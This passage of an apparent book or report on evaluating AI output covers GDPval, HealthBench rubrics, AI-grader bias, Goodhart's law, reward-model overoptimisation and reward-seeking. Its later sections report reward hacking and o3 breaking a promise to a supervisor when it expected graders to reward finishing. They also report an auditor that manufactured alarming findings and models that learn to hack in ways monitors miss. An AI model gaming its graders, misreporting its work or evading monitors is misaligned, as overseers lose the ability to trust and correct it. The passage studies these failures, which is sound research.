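The professionals could sometimes guess which model had produced the work. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, because the professionals were judging that too.

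Two professionals who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, where one choosing a winner and the other calling a tie counted as half an agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. It is tempting to treat 71% as the ceiling for any other judge, but the ceiling may be higher. Suppose there are no ties and each expert independently makes the majority's choice with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

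p² + (1 − p)²,

which is 0.71 when p is about 0.82. A judge who always made the majority's choice would agree with a randomly chosen expert 82% of the time. If instead the experts all agreed on 42% of the tasks and split evenly on the rest, the ceiling would be 71%. In the first case, asking three experts and taking the majority improves the judgement. In the second, it helps very little, because the extra experts are just as divided.

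The overall win rate also doesn't show what the judges valued. Claude did especially well on layout and GPT-5 on accuracy, so the ranking depended on how much each judge cared about layout and accuracy. A win rate counts all losses equally, too. Other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's and most often called it acceptable but weaker. They rated about 3% of these losses as catastrophic, for example because the work contained a wrong diagnosis or would insult a customer.

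GDPval's tasks are also much better defined than "help us do good work". Experts rated 89% of them as well specified, and GPT-5 did worse when researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length and it had to work out the missing context. A high win rate on such tasks is fairly good evidence that a model can do a job somebody has described, but weaker evidence that it can suggest which job to do.

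The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, which ranks models through blind pairwise comparisons. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in that ranking (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the usual scale for such rankings, the newer model would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45, so it may have done less work on each one.

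The research group could run a small version of this test by hiding which assistant wrote each answer and shuffling the order. If B won 60 of 100 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, so luck would be an unlikely but not negligible explanation. At an hour each, the comparisons would take 100 hours of the members' time.

Expert judgement is too expensive to use on every output during training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from human judgements of individual outputs towards reusable methods, including reward models, written criteria and AI graders. Patwardhan and colleagues built an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. They based the grader on OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed with the experts less often when judging outputs from OpenAI's stronger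 models.

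## Written criteria and AI graders

An expert who compares two answers says which is better, but usually doesn't give reasons that anyone else can reuse. A rubric states the reasons in advance as a list of criteria, usually with points. A person or an AI grader (a language model that scores outputs) decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Once experts have written a rubric for a question, graders can use it on any number of answers to that question.

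To write a rubric, the research group would have to replace "help us do good work" with checkable statements, such as "cites only papers that exist" or "says which assumption the argument depends on", and decide how many points each is worth. Medicine has a well-documented example of this process.

### One question from criteria to score

OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of conversations about health, in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the benchmark contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each conversation has its own rubric, made up of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points each. Criteria with negative points describe things a good answer should not do.

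*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) works through a conversation about a haemophilia patient with a large joint bleed. The clinician has given clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure is still dropping and the swelling is getting worse. An assistant made by the researchers' own company recommended fluids and more clotting factor, but it gave no dose and didn't say to call for help.

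| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | no | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | no | 0 |

The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive points:

(−10 + 7)/(10 + 7 + 8) = −3/25 = −0.12.

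An opening sentence telling the clinician to call the rapid response team would have raised the score to 17/25, or 0.68. Adding the dose instead would have raised it only to 5/25, or 0.20, the most an answer can get without the call for help. The points therefore reflect a medical judgement that other good advice can't make up for leaving out that call.

A model's HealthBench score is its average over all conversations. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can score below zero, and that only the average is limited to between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer therefore cancels some of the credit from good ones. Scores of −0.12 and 0.68 average 0.28, but counting the negative score as zero would raise the average to 0.34.

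Some criteria are less compelling than calling for help. *OPD Before RL* (2026) quotes examples from HealthBench's rubric for answering a person whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Instructions for relieving the strain and improving posture earn 9 points, and advice to text less and make more calls earns 6. An answer with excellent exercises would miss those 6 points if it never mentioned calls.

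### How far physicians and the grader agree

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to grade responses against its criteria. The grader receives one criterion at a time and answers only whether the response meets it (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *HealthBench-Psych*).

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of 34 criteria. Usually two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of these cases. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Two people who did that at random would disagree in about 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), so the physicians did better than chance, but not by as much as 77.5% agreement may suggest.

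The grader, GPT-4.1, was about as reliable as the physicians. Both were scored with macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that marked everything as met would score about 0.44 here. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the type of conversation. HealthBench reports agreement of 55% to 75%, both between the grader and physicians and among physicians.

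Differences in strictness between physicians account for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% is specific to the case. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information that could have been supplied, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Uncertainty in the medicine itself barely changed the rate (13.4%). Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation, but the research group could easily fix it by telling its graders what each answer was for.

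OpenAI's *HealthBench Professional* (2026) tries to improve the rubrics themselves. It uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Three or more physicians write and revise each rubric, which should remove some criteria that only one physician would insist on.

### Instability and bias in AI graders

Even if an AI grader agrees with physicians as often as physicians agree with one another, its errors may be more harmful because it can make the same mistake every time. Different physicians' mistakes partly cancel out over many answers.

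Some of the error is random. Zhou and Shbita found that scores on ComplexBench, a test of complicated instructions that relies partly on an AI grader, differed by up to 2% when the same grader marked the same outputs with different random seeds. A two-point lead for B could therefore disappear on regrading. Scores also differed by 2 to 4% between the Chinese and English versions of the test, though some of that may come from models answering better in one language. Flathers and colleagues ran their graders at a setting that removes most of the randomness, which makes verdicts repeatable but no more accurate.

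Other errors favour particular kinds of answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others (2026) in which long medical answers kept high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. It also cites a 2025 study by Wataoka and others, in which AI graders rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did.

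The order in which a grader sees two answers can also affect which one it prefers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran each pairwise comparison twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the winner changed. A rubric avoids the problem if the grader sees only one answer at a time.

Ansari and colleagues tested whether AI models favor their own answers when grading. Eight models answered 620 questions from American physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. After correction for order, models ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven models ranked them. All eight models showed this bias, with or without a rubric. Naming the models made the bias slightly smaller.

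The figure of 1.22 slightly overstates how far a model moves its own answer. If every model moves its own answer up by s places, it pushes the other seven down by s/7 on average. The comparison then measures s + s/7, so a result of 1.22 means s is about 1.07. The measure also can't separate favouritism from shared error, because a model that believes a false claim may both write it and approve of it.

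Pombal and colleagues measured how much AI graders favour their own outputs. On tests where software can determine the right verdict, some graders were over 50% more likely to pass an output on a criterion it had failed if the output was their own. On HealthBench, where the researchers had to use a panel's majority vote as the reference, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. But five of the twelve graders were less lenient towards their own HealthBench answers than towards those of unrelated models.

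Flathers and colleagues found little sign of the problem. They had graders from three companies mark 20 models on HealthBench's 610 conversations about mental health. The graders differed in strictness, with one averaging 0.077 above the overall mean and another 0.045 below it. Once the researchers corrected for this, any preference for a grader's own answers was too small to distinguish from noise. Any two graders also ranked about 97% of model pairs in the same order. But, as with the designs tested on ImageNot, the models differed widely, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 0.176 to Kimi K2.6 at 0.627. The top five were statistically tied, so the agreement is weak evidence about close competitors such as A and B.

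Using graders from several developers helps limit self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote among five graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

### Rubrics as a training reward

A developer can also use a rubric to supply the reward in reinforcement learning when no program can check the answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues did this with about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric, labelling each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. The model in training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. Training raised the probability of the answers that scored above the average for their question.

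Gunjal and colleagues tried both adding up points for separate criteria and having the grader give one mark from 1 to 10 after reading the whole rubric. The single mark worked best overall. Training on it produced HealthBench scores up to 31% higher than training on marks the grader gave without a rubric.

A smaller experiment shows where the gain came from. It used some of HealthBench's conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

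| What the grader used to give its mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the question and answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| HealthBench's human-written rubric | 34.8% |

A rubric and a reference answer each helped by about 8 points, and using both helped by 12. Rubrics written for specific questions did better than a general list used for every question, which had items such as "response is concise". This suggests that a research group would get worse results from applying one page of criteria to everything than from writing criteria for each question.

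GPT-4o-mini supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain could come from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by having three stronger models from different developers grade the same answers. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit. Early in medical training, all three models rejected 39% of these new credits, and by the end they rejected 65%. A typical mistake was to pass a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one. With a stronger training grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

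Using a different grader for the final test is not enough if it is closely related to the training grader. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a medical model that became worse on some criteria during rubric training. A grader from the same family as the training grader detected the decline, but measured it as smaller than an unrelated grader did. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore scores answers throughout training with both the training grader and a stronger one from another family. The gap between their scores stays constant if one grader is simply stricter, but widens if the model is learning to satisfy the training grader in particular. Even graders from different families may miss the same errors, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge.

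### What a list leaves out

The main objection to rubrics is that the criteria people can list miss what makes work good. Mahmoud and colleagues tested something close to this on the medical model they had trained with the stronger grader. Their three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

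On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because 90.2% of their points were for criteria that reward an answer for including something. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting 76.1% of the points on such criteria.

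*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up rubric points. Its medical model, a version of Qwen3-4B, improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's rubrics for individual questions but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. Given only "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in a long text.

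The researchers could see the problem in the reward before any training. They edited answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. They then grouped the criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. This recovered about a third of the loss. A model trained with their full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures, scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

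Better scoring rules can therefore repair some of the damage. The haemophilia rubric has a similar safeguard, since it gives heavy weight to calling for help. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, certain errors likewise force the lowest of five grades. But these rules cover only what somebody thought to list. The evidence for the objection is also limited, because all of these verdicts on overall quality came from AI judges, which may have biases of their own.

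### What a list exposes

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a list of criteria exposes disagreements that a single verdict hides. The logic of Zhou and Shbita's diagrams, for example, improved while their overall score fell. The models turned descriptions into code for Mermaid, a tool that draws diagrams. In one description, a user uploads a document through a phone app, a server checks the user's login, and the app receives a confirmation. A faulty diagram named the app "App" but sent the confirmation to "Application".

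Two AI graders marked the diagrams on criteria including syntax, logic, completeness and the tracking of errors. Adding worked examples to the instructions improved the logic scores. One model's rose by 12.87 points, from 67.71 to 80.58. If there were six equally weighted criteria, that gain would add about 2.1 points to the combined score. For the combined score to fall, the other five criteria must have lost more than 12.87 points in total. If each lost 3 points, the combined score would fall by about 0.4, but raising the weight of logic from one sixth to one fifth would turn this into a small gain.

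A developer who saw only the combined score would probably have dropped the examples, but one who saw the separate scores could keep them and work on completeness. Zhou and Shbita also recommend having a program check whatever it can, such as syntax, and using an AI grader only for the rest. The research group could likewise use software to check whether cited papers exist.

Verdicts without criteria can hide the reasons for large disagreements. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges compared a model's answers to science questions before and after rubric training. One judge preferred the answer from before the training in 1.2% of pairs, and the other did in 90.3%. The verdicts don't show whether the judges disagreed about accuracy, length or something else.

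The reply is right about diagnosis, but it doesn't justify using the total score. The research group can get the benefit of both methods by having members choose between two answers first and mark the criteria afterwards. When two members choose differently, they can discuss any criterion they marked differently. If all their marks agree, they either weight the criteria differently or care about something not on the list.

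### Grading stories

Creative writing is a harder test because originality is part of the aim, and nobody can list in advance what an original story should contain. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (Tan, Choy and colleagues, 2026) gave models the opening and closing sentences of a story and asked them to write the rest. A panel of AI graders judged coherence, realism and whether the plot reached its ending. The panel was about as accurate as an individual human annotator.

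Tan and colleagues measured novelty separately. At each step they sampled ten continuations, sorted them into groups with the same meaning, and calculated

H = −(P₁ ln P₁ + … + P_k ln P_k),

where Pᵢ is the probability of group i. If all ten continuations mean the same thing, H is 0. If they fall into five equally probable groups, H is ln 5, or about 1.61. In a comparison with human judgements of the range of ideas, this measure agreed better than simpler ones, with a kappa of 0.56 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The comparison used practical problems rather than stories, however.

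H describes the range of continuations a model might have written, so a model could have a high H and still produce a dull story. Realism, one of the panel's three criteria, could count against a good ghost story, and none of the three covers style or whether anyone would want to keep reading.

Rubric training nevertheless seems to have helped with writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on WritingBench from 49.2 to 64.6. Two AI judges without a rubric agreed that the writing had improved, and preferred the original model in at most 1.4% of pairs. Extra detail may do less harm in a story than in emergency advice, or AI judges may favor long, detailed prose. Telling these explanations apart would require human readers.

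## What happens to a measure when a system is optimised against it

Rubric training made one medical model's answers more complete but also longer and less accurate, and training on users' ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery. In both cases, the measure had seemed a fair guide to quality, but training a system to raise it made the measure a worse guide. The research group could cause the same problem on a small scale by asking B for 50 research plans and keeping the one an AI grader scores highest.

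### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the better-known version to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes the target. The target here is M, the number people aim at, not V. Optimisation pressure can be light, as when someone picks the better of two answers, or heavy, as in months of reinforcement learning.

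Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- **Regressional:** M is an imperfect guide to V, so selecting for a high M also selects for error. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone will get some who are tall but not very good.
- **Extremal:** M follows V over the usual range but not at extreme values. An instrument for measuring wind may read too low once the wind exceeds what its makers designed it for.
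- **Causal:** Someone raises M in a way that does not raise V. A teacher who alters students' marks has not taught them anything.
- **Adversarial:** Someone with different goals exploits M. Officials in French-colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which describes regressional errors as the easiest to deal with because statistics can correct for them. Extremal errors are harder to anticipate because they may appear suddenly, in conditions that nobody has observed.

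### Selecting for errors

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

M = V + Z,

where Z is an error that is independent of V, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The group picks a plan with M = 4. Its V and Z must add up to 4, and since they have the same distribution, neither is likelier to be the larger. The expected value of each is therefore 2. The plan is a good one, but only half as good as its score suggests.

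If the variances differ, the expected value of a plan with score m is

m × var(V)/(var(V) + var(Z)).

With an error variance of 3, a plan scoring 4 has an expected value of only 1. Correcting for error in this way can change which plan the group should choose. Suppose an unusual plan scores 4 and a conventional one scores 3, but the grader's errors have a variance of 3 for unusual plans and 1 for conventional ones. The conventional plan then has the higher expected value, 1.5 compared with 1. To make this correction, the group has to know how large the grader's errors are, which requires some plans whose value it has learned without the grader.

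Selecting from more plans still raises the expected value of the chosen plan in this model, but with diminishing returns. When both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 50 plans has an expected value of about 1.6, and the best-scoring of 5,000 has an expected value of about 2.6.

### When large errors are not rare enough

The result changes if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that their probability falls slowly as they get larger. Suppose V is still normal, but doubling a large error makes it one-eighth as likely. A plan could reach M = 10 with V = 5 and Z = 5, or with V = 0 and Z = 10. A V of 5 is about 270,000 times less likely than a V of 0, while an error of 10 is only eight times less likely than an error of 5. The plan is therefore over 30,000 times more likely to be an ordinary one with a huge error than a very good one with a smaller error.

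For large scores in this example, the expected value is about 3/M, which is 0.3 at M = 10 and 0.03 at M = 100. Moderate selection yields better plans than no selection, but extreme selection yields plans that are about average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a related result about training. Developers commonly penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, hoping that this will stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model produces output x with probability p₀(x) and the trained model produces it with probability p(x), the divergence is the sum over all outputs of

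p(x) ln(p(x)/p₀(x)).

If the reward's errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high value. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

A model can gain a lot of reward from errors in the measure while staying close to the original model. Suppose one output in a million has a reward error of 1,000 and is otherwise ordinary. If training makes the model produce these outputs 1% of the time, its average reward rises by about 10 points. The KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08, since the other 99% of outputs hardly change. If the errors were instead normally distributed with variance 1, the largest one-in-a-million errors would be about 5, so the same change would add only about 0.05 to the average reward.

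Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme scores from existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They warn that future rewards may have heavy tails, because such tails are common in the real world. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

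### An experiment with an artificial target

To observe V falling while M rises, researchers need a V that they can measure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and defined V as its score. They used this model to choose the better answer in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on most of those choices to serve as proxies, and then optimised a language model against each proxy.

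The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score generally kept rising.

Gao and colleagues fitted these formulas to the change in the large model's score:

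Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised behaviour, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 100 answers gives a divergence of 3.6 and a d of 1.9.

In the best-of-n formula, α sets the initial rate of improvement and β sets how quickly errors overtake it. The true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting level when d is α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the greatest gain would be 1.25, at a d of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall to zero at a d of 5.

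Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it predicted results well for n up to 60,000. That is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger proxies and more training data both allowed more optimisation before the true score declined, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping training early.

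If the errors were normally distributed and independent, V would rise whenever M did, so such errors could not have caused the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal errors. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may have learned to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

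The experiment left out some causes of failure. It treated the large reward model's choices as what people want, but real judges can choose answers that only look good. The language models were also too weak to exploit a grader deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable systems.

### What later experiments added

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the large model's score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

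Gao and colleagues had not found a neat formula for the effect of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the values of possible answers are independent and normally distributed. If people have made C comparisons and the optimised model may move by at most a KL divergence of K, the gain in true value is at most

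σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pC)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' values and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a request. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation cannot raise this limit, because the comparisons do not contain enough information about which answers are good.

The logarithm makes the limit grow very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln C) by only 40%, and raising it another 40% would take about 60 billion comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the target and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the comparisons contained no random errors, a curve based on √(ln C) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxies about equally well, but curves that grew faster, in proportion to C or √C, fitted much worse.

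This suggests that the research group should match the amount of selection to the amount of feedback it has. If its grader was trained on a few hundred of the members' choices, asking for 10,000 plans instead of 50 may mostly turn up plans that score well because of the grader's mistakes.

### Leaving out something people value

A proxy can perfectly measure everything it covers and still lead to a bad result. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who values several things and gives an AI system an objective that mentions only some of them. The paper identifies conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective without limit drives the total value to the person arbitrarily low.

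Suppose the group asks for ten-page reports, with x pages of results and y = 10 − x pages of explanation. A report's value to the members is ln x + ln y, so they want both, but the proxy counts only pages of results.

| Pages of results | Pages of explanation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Raising the proxy improves the report until the two parts are equal, and then makes it worse. As the explanation shrinks towards nothing, the value falls without limit. The curve resembles the one Gao and colleagues found, although this proxy contains no errors.

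The argument assumes that people care about something the proxy omits, and that improving what it includes uses up resources the omitted part needs. It also assumes that the optimisation continues far enough, and that losing the omitted part can reduce the value by more than improving the rest can raise it. If the value were x + y, it would stay at 10 however the pages were divided. If the group insisted on at least two pages of explanation, the value could not fall below 2.77 once the results also had at least two pages.

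The limit on resources can also loosen. If B could fit twice as much material into a report, it might produce the equivalent of 16 pages of results and 4 of explanation. The value would be ln 64, or 4.16, which is more than A could achieve with a perfect balance. The group would be better off with B, even though B would neglect explanation more than a balanced version of A would. A new system is therefore not necessarily worse than its predecessor just because the measure is distorted.

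Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can do better by updating the objective over time. For example, the group could start rewarding explanation when it notices that explanations are getting too short. This works only if members read enough reports to notice.

### From exploiting a measure to thinking about the grader

In reinforcement learning, exploiting the measure is called reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task as intended. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an early example, in which a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent frontier models still do this, in more varied and sophisticated ways than before.

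Unlike the boat, a language model can reason about the reward itself, including who will grade its work and what the grader wants. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this "reward-seeking" from reward hacking. A model might consider cheating on a programming test, decide that a grader would probably notice, and solve the problem properly. It then behaves as intended, but only because it expects a reward for doing so.

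Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one behaviour while the developer wants the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks. The "grader gap" is the percentage of outputs showing a behaviour when the model believes graders reward it, minus the percentage when it believes they reward the opposite.

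The documents describe a grader whose preferences conflict with another authority's, because a model that learned only the grader's preferences might treat them as the users' preferences too. The researchers also avoided stating the grader's preference in the request, because a model might discount it there or detect that it was being tested.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed graders rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed they rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before it read any of the documents, the late version already broke the promise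 close to 87% of the time.

The gap also tended to widen across 14 programming evaluations that used harmless features such as quotation mark style. The model's preferences between users, developers and a fictional law changed comparatively little, so it was not simply becoming more obedient to everyone.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes checks on models with known tendencies. Models trained to please one authority showed the largest gap for that authority. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its grader gap from 33 to 86 points, though the gap changed far less in a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5.

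The growth in o3's gap may not be typical. vigji (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The amount or kind of training may explain the difference, but two models are too few to tell which.

### Why training can spread such traits

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce a mathematical framework for this question. It separates the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies a similar process using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. The part of the equation that concerns selection is

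change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with w ÷ average of w,

where w is the factor by which training multiplies an output's probability, before rescaling so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers include a guess about what the grader checks, and each training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 relative to the rest. Their share rises to 11.8% after one step and to about 81% after 20. This can happen even if the guesses did not earn the reward, as long as they keep appearing in answers that earn more than average.

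*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a model learning to solve GSM8K problems. The experiment fixed each pattern's strength for any given answer, so its average strength could change only if the model produced different answers. A pattern's initial correlation with reward predicted whether its average strength would rise or fall over 20 training steps, but not exactly how much.

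Van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. A trick for skipping one kind of test earns rewards only where that test appears, while working out what a grader rewards can help in almost any environment. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

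This prediction is awkward for developers, who often add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow tricks. Højmark and colleagues add that a model that correctly anticipates its grader behaves exactly like one that wants to do the task well. Training on its reward then has nothing to correct.

### Remedies and the information they need

Despite Goodhart's law, some optimisation can be useful. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the true score rose before it fell. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, choosing the best of four answers would give a gain of 0.67, more than half the maximum gain, which would take about 1,400 answers to reach. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works that propose limiting optimisation to protect against badly specified objectives, and such limits can themselves be used as a decision rule.

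Finding the best stopping point, though, requires knowing where V begins to fall. Gao and colleagues could measure V because their target was another reward model. The research group has only the grader's scores, which may keep rising past that point.

Fresh feedback can delay the decline. If developers divide the training into k rounds and build a new reward model from new comparisons before each round, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, that the distances from each round add up to d, and that the new comparisons reflect the target. If people cannot tell flattery from good advice, a reward model built from their new comparisons will still score flattery highly.

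A measure held out of training can reveal that a system is exploiting the reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an auditor, a model that investigates other models for hidden bad behaviour. A good investigation is hard to define. When they scored each investigation separately, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and some of the investigated models had no hidden bad behaviour.

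On separate tests, the resulting auditor scored 72.7 for quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely raised false alarms. Rosu and Wang had planted the bad behaviours in the training cases, so they knew which models had them. The research group cannot set up a known answer in this way when it asks which plan will matter in five years. A held-out test may also fail to expose a reward-seeking model if the model recognises the test and works out what the grader will reward.

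Hu and colleagues explain that penalising the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This also prevented some hacks that the monitor had missed. However, they tested only small models and simple monitors, and the method still needs a monitor that recognises some hacks.

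Another approach is to use an ensemble of reward models, so that an output must score well on all or most of them. Aouad and colleagues cite 2023 research by Jacob Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. As with benchmarks, averaging reduces the errors that differ between models, but not those they share. Suppose V has variance 1, and each model's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with variance 0.5. If one model gives an output a score of 4, its expected V is 2. If four models give it an average of 4, its expected V is about 2.5, and with the same average from any number of models, it stays below 2.7. Detecting the shared error requires a judgement of the output from outside the ensemble.

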